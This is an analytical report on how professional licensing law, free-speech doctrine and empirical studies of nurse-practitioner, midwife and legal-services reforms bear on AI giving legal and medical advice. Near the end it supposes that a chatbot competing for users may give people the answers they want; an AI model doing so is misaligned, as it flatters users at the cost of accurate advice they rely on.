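Georgia's governor had approved the rule under the state's new supervision law. In 2020 a panel of the federal appeals court held that his approval did not entitle the board members to dismissal, because the company plausibly alleged that nobody had really reviewed the rule. The full court ruled in 2021 that the board members had appealed too early and sent the case back. SmileDirectClub filed for bankruptcy in September 2023 and closed that December, leaving some customers partway through treatment.

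Orthodontists had warned that moving teeth without X-rays or an examination could cause damage, and some customers did report painful bites and injured teeth. The number of customers harmed is unknown, partly because the company asked people who wanted refunds to sign nondisclosure agreements. In a 2023 settlement with the District of Columbia's attorney general, it agreed to release more than 17,000 customers from these agreements. Not all of them had injuries, and about two million people used the service, but such agreements make harm look rarer than it is. Without the professions' complaints, regulators might have learned of the problem much later.

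This is the best case for the boards, although Georgia's rule was not the best remedy. The scan was the safest part of the process. The danger came from moving teeth that had hidden disease, and a dentist in the building could prevent that only by examining the patient. California's 2019 requirement that a dentist review recent X-rays before treatment addressed this danger more directly. Customers whose aligners stopped coming needed some guarantee that another provider would finish the work, which neither rule provided.

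### LegalZoom and the North Carolina bar

North Carolina's State Bar sent LegalZoom a cease-and-desist letter in 2008, claiming that its online documents were the unauthorized practice of law. The bar did not follow up with a lawsuit, and LegalZoom kept selling the documents. In 2011, LegalZoom sued the bar to settle the question. In the dental case, the bar filed a brief supporting the dentists, and LegalZoom joined one supporting the FTC.

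LegalZoom added a federal antitrust suit for $10.5 million in June 2015, four months after the ruling. The bar settled in October, agreeing that LegalZoom could continue if a North Carolina lawyer reviewed its templates and it told customers that the templates were no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In 2016 the legislature wrote similar conditions into law for all such companies, which must also register with the bar.

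The dispute lasted seven years without producing good evidence of harm or of safety. Rhode and Ricca note that suits against online legal products generally settle without examples of injured customers. In LegalZoom's survey, nine out of ten customers said they would recommend it, but customers are poor judges of whether a will is valid. Having a lawyer review the templates was a sensible compromise because each template can be checked once for everyone who uses it, but this would not work for ChatGPT, which has no templates.

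### A law firm's chatbot in South Korea

In March 2024 the South Korean law firm DR & AJU launched a free chatbot that answered the public's legal questions. It ran on a language model from Naver, the country's largest search company. The Korean Bar Association began disciplinary proceedings, objecting that the firm had partnered with a technology company and advertised free advice. The firm took the chatbot offline that October, and the association disciplined lawyers at the firm.

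The association also doubted that a chatbot could give reliable answers, but its case was about who ran and promoted the service rather than about a client who had lost money or missed a deadline. The chatbot was available for only about seven months, so there is little evidence about whether the feared harm would have occurred.

In a similar dispute in 2023, Korea's competition authority had fined the national and Seoul bar associations a billion won each (roughly $800,000) for stopping lawyers from advertising on LawTalk, a website that helps people find a lawyer. The justice ministry cancelled disciplinary action against 123 lawyers who had used the site. But in 2024 a Seoul court cancelled the fines, siding with the associations, which argued that they were exercising public authority over lawyers.

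The Korean Bar Association could discipline DR & AJU's lawyers but not OpenAI. As a result, Koreans lost access to the law firm's chatbot but could still ask ChatGPT the same questions.

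## Free speech and federal law as limits on state licensing rules

Antitrust law lets a state legislature ban a competitor outright, but the First Amendment, which forbids states to abridge the freedom of speech, may not. The amendment offers little protection to an unlicensed surgeon, because an operation isn't speech, but legal advice and talk therapy consist of words. A state that reserves them for licence holders restricts who may say certain things to whom, and people without a licence can ask a court to make the state justify the rule.

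Courts review licensing rules challenged on free-speech grounds under one of three standards. Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show that the law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Under rational-basis review, the state need only show that the law is rationally related to a legitimate aim, and it normally needs no evidence.

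Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech based on its content, and intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict speech regardless of content, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night. They usually apply rational-basis review to laws about conduct, so much of the argument in licensing cases is about whether giving advice is speech or conduct.

### Pregnancy clinics, drone maps and a vet's emails

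Several federal appeals courts used to treat what professionals tell their clients as "professional speech", a separate category that states could regulate more freely. The Supreme Court rejected that category in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics to post a notice about state services, including abortion, and the Court held that the requirement probably failed even intermediate scrutiny. But the Court accepted that states may regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, such as by requiring doctors to explain the risks of an operation before performing it.

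Lower courts then disagreed about how far that exception goes. Michael Jones, a self-taught drone photographer in North Carolina, wanted to sell aerial maps that customers could use to measure land. The state's surveying board told him that he needed a surveyor's licence, which someone with only a high-school diploma needs at least seven years of supervised experience to get. Judge Wynn (2024) ruled for the board in *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*. He asked whether the work had legal, economic, health or safety consequences, whether it took place in private, and whether the state might be suppressing unpopular opinions. A faulty map could lead a customer to build across a neighbour's boundary, and nobody suspected the board of suppressing Jones's opinions. Wynn concluded that the law regulated conduct, and he applied a weak form of intermediate scrutiny under which common sense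 can replace evidence.

That approach would make most licensing rules for AI advice easy to defend, since an answer about eviction or chest pain clearly has consequences. In 2019, the same appeals court had upheld North Carolina's ban on corporations practising law, in a case about a trade association that wanted its staff lawyers to advise members by phone, much as the motor clubs had done in the 1930s.

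Four months after the drone ruling, the federal appeals court for Texas reached a different result for Ronald Hines, a retired and disabled veterinarian who answered pet owners' questions by email. Texas had fined him $500 and put him on probation because he had not first examined the animals or visited where they lived. In *Hines v. Pardue*, Judge Willett (2024) reasoned that Texas was regulating Hines's speech, because it did not object to him studying a video of an injured bird, only to him telling the owner how to make a splint.

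The court then asked for evidence of harm, and Texas had very little. Its experts described studies in which physical examinations found hidden problems in apparently healthy dogs and cats, and they thought five of Hines's replies fell below the standard of care. But they could not identify an animal he had harmed, and the state's own literature review found no published reports of substandard care by remote vets. The rule therefore failed intermediate scrutiny. An AI company would want the same test applied to it, but Hines held a veterinary licence, so the ruling does not establish that someone without one could have sent the same emails.

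### Free advice on a one-page form

Debt cases make up about a quarter of the lawsuits in New York's state courts, and in 70 to 90 percent of them the defendant never responds and loses by default. Defendants can respond on a one-page state form with a box for each common defence. Some boxes are easy to understand, but one refers to "laches", a legal doctrine on unreasonable delay. The non-profit Upsolve wanted to train people who weren't lawyers to tell debtors, free of charge, which boxes to tick. John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, volunteered, and 114 people signed a petition saying they would like his advice. All sides agreed that giving it would break the state's law against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL).

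In the Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), New York argued that it was regulating the work of applying law to facts, which happens before anyone speaks. The court replied that the state presumably would not prosecute a volunteer who worked out the advice but never gave it. It held that one-to-one legal advice is speech, but that the state's unauthorized practice of law (UPL) statute is content-neutral because it covers advisers to creditors and debtors alike, whatever the advice. The court therefore sent the case back for review under intermediate scrutiny. It left open whether drafting court papers, one of the things Nippon accuses OpenAI of doing, is also speech.

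Judge Kaplan ruled for the state in March 2026 (*Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*). He found that the law left Upsolve plenty of other ways to speak, since it could publish its whole training guide online. The volunteers could also earn a licence, or complete two semesters of law school and work under an approved legal aid organisation. Upsolve's promise that its advice would be reliable did not matter, because the test was whether licensing protects the public from everyone who might give such advice.

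Kaplan dismissed the case without requiring New York to produce evidence of harm. That is hard to reconcile with *Hines*, although both judges said they were applying intermediate scrutiny. By the end of that month, the Supreme Court had refused to review the Second Circuit's ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). Upsolve has appealed again, and Shapiro's *Amicus Brief* calls the need for evidence the important question. If the appeals court demands evidence, Rhode and Ricca's finding that most UPL officials could not recall a serious injury in the past year would become a problem for New York. Berry and Greenberg (2026), in *Upsolve v. James*, go further, arguing that the state criminalizes a conversation because of its content, which would require strict scrutiny.

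### What *Chiles* decided

The Supreme Court ruled in a case about talk therapy the day after it declined to hear Upsolve's case. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado, where a 2019 law forbids licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. She uses no drugs or physical techniques. The lower courts had treated her counselling as professional conduct and upheld the law under rational-basis review.

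In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices found that Colorado was choosing between viewpoints by letting a counsellor help a gay teenager accept his orientation but not help him try to change it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that calling speech a "treatment" does not turn it into conduct. He also narrowed the exception for laws that affect speech only incidentally. It covers speech closely tied to a separate unlawful act, and laws that restrict conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. For instance, a ban on outdoor fires can lawfully stop someone from burning a flag in protest.

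Colorado must now satisfy strict scrutiny in *Chiles v. Salazar*. The Tenth Circuit returned the case to the trial court in May 2026. A dissenting judge thought the appeals court could probably resolve the case itself.

The ruling does not abolish licences for people who work with words. Gorsuch distinguished a state's traditional power to set qualifications from a power to dictate a professional's opinions, and the Court did not say how to test the qualifications. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a health care rule that restricts a subject without taking sides would be a harder case, and might not deserve strict scrutiny. The law therefore depends on the kind of rule:

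| What the rule does | Example | Test after *Chiles* |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids an adviser to express one view | Colorado's ban on conversion talk therapy | Strict scrutiny |
| Restricts a subject without taking sides | A ban on discussing drug doses | Strict scrutiny as a general rule, but two justices might relax it in health care |
| Limits who may give individual advice | New York's UPL law | Unsettled; intermediate scrutiny in New York |
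| Forbids false claims to hold a licence | California's AB 489 | Usually none, because misleading commercial claims are not protected |

*Chiles* makes Wynn's approach doubtful. He treated a profession's work as conduct partly because mistakes have serious consequences, but Colorado also said it was preventing serious harm, and that did not make Chiles's words conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect other laws on medical practice. Yet MGM Law's *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear Jones's drone case three weeks after *Chiles*. He was still asking it to reconsider in June. A refusal does not endorse the ruling below, but the Court did not tell the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Chiles*, as it could have.

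### When the speaker is software

The speakers in these cases were all human. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's words came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

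Free speech rulings about people who use AI are of limited help to companies whose chatbots give advice. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-made election content in August 2025. But people had made and posted that content, so they could rely on their own right to speak. Nobody at OpenAI chooses the words that ChatGPT sends to a tenant. The company can argue that it expresses itself by training the model and deciding how it should behave. That argument is stronger when the output follows a deliberate rule, such as one on how to discuss suicide, than when the chatbot gives the wrong filing deadline.

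The user's right to receive information is a stronger basis, and Conway did allow Character Technologies to invoke it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not have to decide whether a foreign government had any. In 1976 the Court applied similar reasoning to a licensed profession. Virginia had forbidden pharmacists to advertise drug prices, and consumers who wanted that information sued and won.

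But a listener's right does not give a chatbot more protection than a human adviser. The people who signed Pastor Udo-Okon's petition wanted to hear his advice, and the courts still applied intermediate scrutiny. State restrictions on ChatGPT would face the same test if its answers are fully protected speech, and an easier one if they aren't.

### New York's UPL law and Illinois's therapy ban

Suppose New York's attorney general sues a company whose chatbot tells tenants which defence fits their eviction cases. Under the Second Circuit's ruling, such advice is speech when a person gives it. The state would argue that it wants to protect tenants from incompetent advice, and a court would almost certainly accept that interest as important. The company could still publish general guides to eviction law, just as Upsolve can publish its training guide.

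One of Kaplan's reasons was that the law is a restriction rather than a prohibition, because anyone willing to study can get a licence. For the company, though, the law is a prohibition, because software can't get a licence and New York bars most corporations from practising law. The North Carolina trade association lost its case even though corporations could not qualify there either. New York's law would therefore probably survive, unless the new Upsolve appeal establishes that the state needs evidence.

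Illinois's ban on AI therapy is easier to attack than New York's licence for counsellors, which survived intermediate scrutiny in *Brokamp v. James* (2023). Kaplan explains that the judges in *Brokamp* relied on a narrow definition of counselling, limited to an organised setting and the treatment of a disorder. Illinois's ban also covers services that "improve" mental health. It exempts religious counselling, which a company could call favouritism based on what the counsellor says. But the ban doesn't favour one view of mental health over another, so *Chiles* does not automatically require strict scrutiny.

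Illinois has a weaker historical argument than New York because states licensed doctors and lawyers long before they licensed counsellors. The US Supreme Court noted that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently passed only in 1976. Federal courts in Illinois must also follow the Seventh Circuit's August 2025 ruling in *Richwine v. Matuszak*. The court found that, even under intermediate scrutiny, Indiana had probably violated the First Amendment by applying its funeral licensing law to a woman who advised families on planning for death.

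The weakest part of the Illinois Act is probably its ban on sending clients a chatbot's therapeutic messages even after a licensed therapist has approved them. The therapist has the qualifications the state requires, and she arguably makes a message her own speech by approving it. Illinois could defend the rule as protection against careless approval, but it would need to explain why it lets her approve an AI-drafted treatment plan. Illinois has a better argument for restricting apps with no therapist, because their developers usually have no licence to lose and may not notice when a user is in danger.

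### What the FDA's approval does not override

Federal law can also override a state's rule directly, but medical device law does so less often than its broad coverage suggests. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, with exceptions for wellness apps and some tools that support clinicians. States may not impose requirements on a device's safety or effectiveness that differ from the FDA's. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), this rule blocked a patient's claims over a heart catheter that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared because it resembled an older product. Most medical AI reaches the market through this less demanding route.

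Neither route gives software a licence to practise. The FDA's regulations preserve states' licensing requirements for medicine, nursing, optometry and related professions. Congress has also told the FDA not to interfere when practitioners choose how to use a lawfully sold device on their patients. The FDA therefore judges the product and the state decides who may use it on a patient, so FDA clearance for Visibly's vision test did not lift South Carolina's ban.

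The boundary is less clear when a state bans the product itself. If the FDA fully approved an AI therapist for depression and Illinois kept it off the market as unsafe, the maker could argue that the state was second-guessing the FDA. Illinois would answer that its Act regulates who provides therapy. Vermont and Rhode Island have mostly avoided the problem by exempting federally cleared products.

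Prescribing works similarly. Federal law requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug, and state law determines who is licensed. H.R. 238, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as such a practitioner if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill would therefore not override any state's licensing law. It might not cover Utah's pilots, which rely on agreements that waive state rules rather than on a statute that names AI as a prescriber. The bill went to committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

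### Executive Order 14365 and a national rule

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump tried to curb state AI laws through Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order also threatened some states' federal broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and five of the seven state laws on AI therapy took effect after Trump signed the order.

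The order also called for a bill to replace state AI laws with a national framework, and the White House published its recommendations in March 2026. The White House wanted Congress to override burdensome state AI laws but leave in place states' general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection. It also wanted to stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI. Congress had not enacted these recommendations by early December 2026.

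If Congress did, ordinary UPL laws would probably survive, because they also bar unlicensed people from giving the same legal advice. Vermont's therapy law would be more vulnerable. The state lets some unlicensed people offer psychotherapy, so a company could argue that its service would be lawful without AI.

Congress could also create a national licence, as it has in effect done for patent work. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not stop Alexander Sperry, a non-lawyer registered with the federal Patent Office, from preparing patent applications in the state. A federal licence for an AI service could displace state rules in the same way, but only for the tasks that Congress chose. Congress would also have to create a federal office to oversee licensees in family law or psychotherapy, whereas the Patent Office already tested patent practitioners and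 could discipline them.

### The states' case

States have long regulated professions, and the Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's medical licensing requirement in 1889. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter in *Chiles*, argued that a counsellor treating a child is providing health care, so a state should be able to stop harmful treatment even if the treatment is only talk. Gorsuch answered that malpractice law already deals with bad advice, and that it leaves room for free speech because the patient must prove an injury. But a debtor who ticks the wrong box may lose his case without learning that he had a defence. He is unlikely to sue over it, and a state that can act only after an injury would do little for him.

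States can also try different rules. Utah lets AI renew prescriptions while Illinois forbids it to provide therapy, and a single national rule would have prevented at least one of those experiments. Other states can copy the Utah pilots if they go well, and any harm would be mostly confined to Utah. Companies reply that they can't easily build a different chatbot for each state and will tend to follow the strictest rule everywhere. That is a real drawback, though Ash closed its sign-up page in Illinois and stayed open elsewhere.

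The argument for local control is less persuasive when a state doesn't check whether its rule works. Texas defended its physical examination requirement for vets through more than a decade of litigation and never identified an animal that Hines had harmed. Meanwhile, the state had dropped the same requirement for doctors, allowing them to see human patients online first.

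## What happened when scope-of-practice rules were loosened or tightened

States rarely change their licensing rules at the same time, so researchers can compare them to test whether a rule works. Most of the best evidence concerns nurse practitioners, registered nurses with advanced degrees who diagnose and prescribe. AI raises much the same question as they do about what happens when the law lets a cheaper provider do a profession's work.

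### How researchers isolate a rule's effect

Suppose one state lets nurse practitioners work without a physician's supervision, while a neighbouring state keeps its supervision rule. The average price of a check-up then changes like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that dropped the rule | $100 | $104 | +$4 |
| State that kept the rule | $95 | $105 | +$10 |

Prices rose by $4 in the state that passed the reform and by $10 in the neighboring state, which didn't. If prices in the first state would otherwise have risen by $10 too, the reform lowered them by $6. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

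The estimate depends on that assumption. Suppose a large insurer in the first state had just negotiated lower fees, so that prices there would have risen by only $6 without the reform. Then the reform lowered the price by only $2, and the insurer's deal accounts for the other $4. The estimate could also be wrong if the legislature acted because a doctor shortage was getting worse, or if patients from the neighboring state crossed the border for cheaper check-ups. Researchers usually check that both groups of states were following similar trends before the reform, but this can't rule out the effect of something else that changed at the same time.

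Another problem arises when states reform on different dates. Older methods often compared later reformers with early ones, whose reforms might still have been taking effect. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each reforming state only with states that had not yet reformed.

### Independence for nurse practitioners

*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that stricter rules on nurse practitioners raised the price of a well-child visit, a routine check-up, by 3 to 16 percent. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and physicians earned less, which suggests that the two compete for some of the same work. The study found no sign that stricter rules made care safer. But one of its measures was infant mortality, which is not a sensitive measure of check-up quality because errors such as a missed ear infection hardly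 ever cause a death.

Mental health is a more sensitive test, because many Americans live far from anyone who can prescribe an antidepressant. Alexander and Schnell (2017), in *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered*, studied 18 states that let nurse practitioners prescribe independently between 1990 and 2014. People there reported 0.17 fewer days of poor mental health a month, about 5 percent of the average. Deaths linked to poor mental health also seemed to fall, but the national estimate was too imprecise to rely on. (The measure included suicides, accidental poisonings and several other kinds of accident.)

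The benefits were larger where psychiatrists were scarce. In counties with fewer than one per 30,000 people, deaths linked to mental health fell by a further 11 percent and suicides by a further 7 percent. This makes the result more believable, since a new prescriber should matter most to people who didn't have one. Alexander and Schnell also found no link between the timing of the laws and unemployment, insurance coverage or the number of local doctors.

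A few states have given psychologists prescribing rights too. According to *Deaths of Despair Prescriptive Authority of Psychologists and Suicides* (2021), suicide rates fell among several groups, including men and white people, after five states did so. Because the study covered only five states and tested several groups, some of these declines could be due to chance.

Newer work on nurse practitioners is less favourable. *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025) covers states that gave nurse practitioners full independence between 2010 and 2019. Patients with three or more chronic conditions began to see nurse practitioners more often and physicians less. More people learned that they had high blood pressure, diabetes or arthritis, but people rated their own health slightly lower. Emergency visits rose among the sickest patients, while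 hospital stays did not change. *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence* (Ahn, 2026) finds that a visit to an independent nurse practitioner was 3.9 percentage points more likely to end in a prescription than a visit to one with restricted practice.

The lower ratings might reflect the new diagnoses. A woman who has just learned that she has diabetes may feel less healthy, even though she is better off knowing. But some of the diagnoses may have been unnecessary, and Ahn found only limited evidence that nurse practitioners followed the guidelines on antibiotics. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health*, by contrast, reports that parents rated their children's health higher after similar reforms. Patients and parents can't see an early disease, so their ratings are an uncertain guide in both studies.

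Dillender, Lo Sasso and colleagues (2022) found that after the reforms, employers advertised more jobs for nurse practitioners, whose earnings rose, but the number employed increased only slightly. Training a nurse practitioner takes years, and this slow growth in supply limited how much the reforms could do for patients.

### The veterans' emergency departments

The strongest evidence for physicians comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces. In December 2016 it let its nurse practitioners work unsupervised, even in states that normally required supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) analysed 1.1 million later visits to 44 of the agency's emergency departments.

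The nurse practitioners' patients were younger and healthier than the physicians' patients, which makes the nurse practitioners look better in a simple comparison. Their patients spent an average of 120 minutes in the department, compared with 175 for physicians' patients, and fewer of them later had a hospital stay that good care might have prevented.

To get around this, Chan and Chen used staff schedules. Departments set these months in advance, so the number of nurse practitioners on duty on a given day should be unrelated to who falls ill that day. Patients were more likely to see a nurse practitioner when more were on duty. By comparing similar days with different numbers on duty, Chan and Chen could estimate what happened to patients who saw a nurse practitioner only because of the schedule.

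Those patients stayed 11 percent longer (about 18 minutes), and their visits cost 7 percent more (about $66). Preventable hospital stays over the next 30 days rose by a quarter of a percentage point, which is 20 percent of the average rate. Deaths did not clearly differ, but the estimate is imprecise and compatible with anything from 34 fewer to 11 more deaths per 10,000 patients.

Nurse practitioners ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often than physicians did. That is sensible for someone who is less sure of a diagnosis, but it takes time and money. Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as physicians, but Chan and Chen estimated that the extra care would cost more than the lower wages saved. If nurse practitioners saw a quarter of the system's emergency patients, the system would spend a net $129 million more a year than if physicians saw everyone.

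The gap in costs was 25 percent for patients with the most dangerous conditions, such as heart attacks and kidney failure, but only 7 percent for patients with relatively few other illnesses. Productivity also varied more within each profession than it differed on average between the two. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician 38 percent of the time.

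The American Medical Association, which campaigns against independent practice, presents the study as clear proof that nurse practitioners provide costlier and worse emergency care. Chan was more careful in his interview with the association, published as Smith's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*. "This is not a statement that every physician outperforms every NP," he said. The Emergency Nurses Association had concerns about the method, but in *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* it mostly stressed the staffing crisis and the benefits of nurse practitioners.

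Chan and Chen did not compare supervised nurse practitioners with unsupervised ones, which is a bigger limitation, at least for anyone defending supervision rules. They showed that physicians did better on average, but they did not test whether physician supervision would have closed the gap. Chan told the association that he would like to see research on whether supervision, further training or decision support could close it.

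### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because emergency patients are sicker than people who come for a check-up. Most of the rest of the disagreement comes from differences in the care patients would otherwise have had. Chan and Chen's patients would have seen a physician, while many people in Alexander and Schnell's underserved counties would have seen nobody.

Suppose physicians successfully treat 90 of every 100 patients and nurse practitioners treat 80, while nobody recovers without care. If a reform moves 100 patients from physicians to nurse practitioners, ten fewer of them recover. But if it also brings in 20 people who would have gone untreated, 16 of them recover, for a net gain of six, even though nurse practitioners are worse at the job. Alexander and Schnell, like Kleiner, measured the combined effect on a whole state, while Chan and Chen measured only the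 effect of moving patients from physicians to nurse practitioners. The net effect depends on how many people would otherwise go untreated, so a city hospital with plenty of physicians and a rural county with none could reasonably want different rules.

### When physicians respond to competition

A new rival can also change how incumbents behave. Between 2006 and 2018, nearly a third of states let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs, such as opioids, on their own. In *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing*, Currie, Li and Schnell (2023) found that general practitioners responded by prescribing more opioids and more anti-anxiety drugs. They also prescribed both to the same patient on the same day more often, which federal guidelines strongly advise against, and fatal overdoses rose.

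The researchers think physicians prescribed more to keep patients who might otherwise have gone to a nurse practitioner. Consistent with this, prescribing rose more in places with more nurse practitioners per general practitioner, and it didn't change among specialists who don't compete with nurse practitioners. Physicians also did not prescribe more of the drugs the new laws did not affect.

These findings conflict with earlier ones. In 2020 the legal scholar Benjamin McMichael argued that independence for nurse practitioners had reduced physicians' opioid prescribing. Currie and colleagues reply that differences between the two analyses fully explain the disagreement. Their results are harder to reconcile with those of Alexander and Schnell, who found signs of fewer deaths in a measure that included overdoses. Alexander and Schnell's earlier paper covers a longer period and focuses on the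 right to prescribe any drugs independently, including antidepressants, while the Currie paper, which Schnell also worked on, is about controlled drugs. The benefits of antidepressants may have outweighed the harm from opioids in the earlier period but not in the later one. Nobody has shown this, though, so the overall effect on deaths remains uncertain.

Shakya studied nurse practitioners' own opioid prescriptions to Medicare patients and found that wider authority had not made their prescribing less safe. If Currie and colleagues are right, at least some of the harm came from physicians, whom the old rules had shielded from competition.

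### Midwives and the first licensing laws

The best evidence that licensing saves lives comes from American midwifery between 1900 and 1940. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared death rates in states before and after they began to license midwives. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or roughly 50 deaths per 100,000 births, from a base of about 650. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War, so if licensing helped only their patients, it reduced those women's risk by about 18 percent.

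Anderson and colleagues also checked whether better hygiene in general might have produced the same decline. Cleaner habits should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, but the midwife laws had no apparent effect on those deaths.

Doctors campaigned for the laws, and some wanted to abolish midwives altogether. Yet studies from the time found that mothers died more often under a doctor's care than under a trained midwife's, partly because doctors carried infections from their other patients. The laws therefore protected the public, even though doctors wanted them for partly bad reasons.

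There was no regulation before these laws, and some of them required little. Mississippi judged midwives on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, without an exam. Adding requirements to an existing system may achieve much less. In a 2017 study described by Anderson and colleagues, requiring physicians to supervise nurse-midwives, who were already licensed, had no effect on birth weights or injuries to babies but made caesareans more likely.

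Modern licensing can also loosen the rules for midwives. Kiser studied states that licensed midwives without nursing qualifications between 1989 and 2021. Home births rose by 20 to 30 percent, with little evidence of an effect on the health of mothers or babies. The change mattered most for low-risk pregnancies, so the study provides less evidence about the safety of home births for women with complications.

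### Home repairs booked online

Stricter licensing of electricians, painters and other home-service professionals seems to raise prices without making customers happier. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) analysed more than a million requests on an American website where professionals bid for jobs. The site displayed a badge once it had verified a professional's licence, which took about six days. A professional's chance of winning a job did not change noticeably when the badge appeared, but it jumped after the first customer review. In a separate survey, fewer than 1 percent of customers named a licence among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

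The researchers then compared states and occupations with stricter and looser requirements. Farronato and colleagues confirmed in the version they published in 2024 that stricter rules went with fewer competitors and higher prices, but not with greater satisfaction. This comparison is weaker evidence than a before-and-after study because strict states may differ in other ways, although the researchers could control for details as fine as the size of the house.

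Customer satisfaction is also a poor measure of hidden danger. A customer can see whether a painter was tidy, but not whether an electrician left a fault inside a wall that will start a fire in ten years. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say they may also have missed very rare but serious mistakes. Errors in legal advice are often hard for the client to see too.

### Legal services in Utah and Arizona

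Legal services have had far fewer experiments. In August 2020, Utah's supreme court opened a regulatory sandbox, separate from the state's later medical AI pilots. It let approved companies have non-lawyer owners or provide legal help through unlicensed people and software. One such company, Rasa Legal, helps people clear their criminal records. Companies had to report regularly on their services and complaints. The office in charge looked for clients who got a wrong legal result, failed to use a right because of ignorance or bad advice, or bought a service they didn't need.

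The office's reports covered tens of thousands of services, with roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand. This suggests that obvious harm was rare, but complaints miss mistakes that clients don't notice, and the rate isn't compared with that for similar cases at ordinary law firms. Most of the companies still relied on lawyers, so the rate is little evidence of how safe software is without them.

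Researchers at Stanford counted 39 authorised companies in the sandbox in 2022 but only 11 in 2025, after the court had narrowed the programme to focus on services that would reach more Utahns in need of legal help. The change gave the remaining companies a clearer public purpose but left fewer companies to learn from.

Arizona, by contrast, permanently dropped its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms in January 2021. The Stanford researchers counted 19 of the new firms, which the state calls alternative business structures, in 2022 and 136 by April 2025. Each must have a lawyer responsible for compliance, and licensed professionals still do the legal work, so the reform tests looser rules on who may invest in a law firm, not on who may give legal advice. Many of the firms handle injury claims, for which clients could already find lawyers willing to work for a share of the winnings. The reform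 may have done less for tenants and debtors, whose cases usually produce no winnings.

Arizona's licensed legal paraprofessionals are a closer parallel to nurse practitioners. They may represent clients in certain family, civil and minor criminal cases without a lawyer's supervision. A useful study would compare their clients' outcomes with those of similar people before the reform, many of whom would have had no help.

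### What carries over to AI

Researchers could study AI rules with the same before-and-after method, for example by comparing Illinois with states that have not banned AI therapy. They would first have to measure whether the ban changed how many people discuss their problems with software. Otherwise, finding no effect on suicides might mean only that people had switched to ChatGPT.

The shortage that limited the nurse practitioner reforms would not limit AI, because a company can serve another user at almost no cost. Loosening the rules for AI could cut prices and widen access far more than any of the reforms above, but a harmful product could also reach millions of people before anyone had studied it.

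An AI model's mistakes also spread differently from a clinician's. Chan and Chen's main sample included 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 physicians, each with their own weaknesses. If one nurse practitioner has learned the wrong dose of a drug, only her patients are at risk, and a colleague may notice that her prescriptions look odd. An AI model with the same error may give the wrong dose to everyone who asks, so no single answer will stand out. The company can correct the model for all its users at once, which would be impossible with 156 people, but somebody has to find the error first. A regulator would therefore need to know which errors an AI repeats, as well as how many it makes on average.

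Alexander and Schnell could use 25 years of data because the job of a nurse practitioner changed slowly, but a company may replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year without changing the product's name. A careful study of the chatbot's effects could therefore be out of date by the time it is published. The new version may be better overall but worse at a particular task, such as recognising a dangerous drug combination.

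The opioid findings may apply most directly to AI. A company whose chatbot competes for users has the same reason as those general practitioners to give people the answer they want, and so does a doctor whose patients could ask the chatbot instead. Testing the chatbot's accuracy would not show how its arrival had changed the doctor's prescribing.

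## How often AI advice goes wrong, and compared with what

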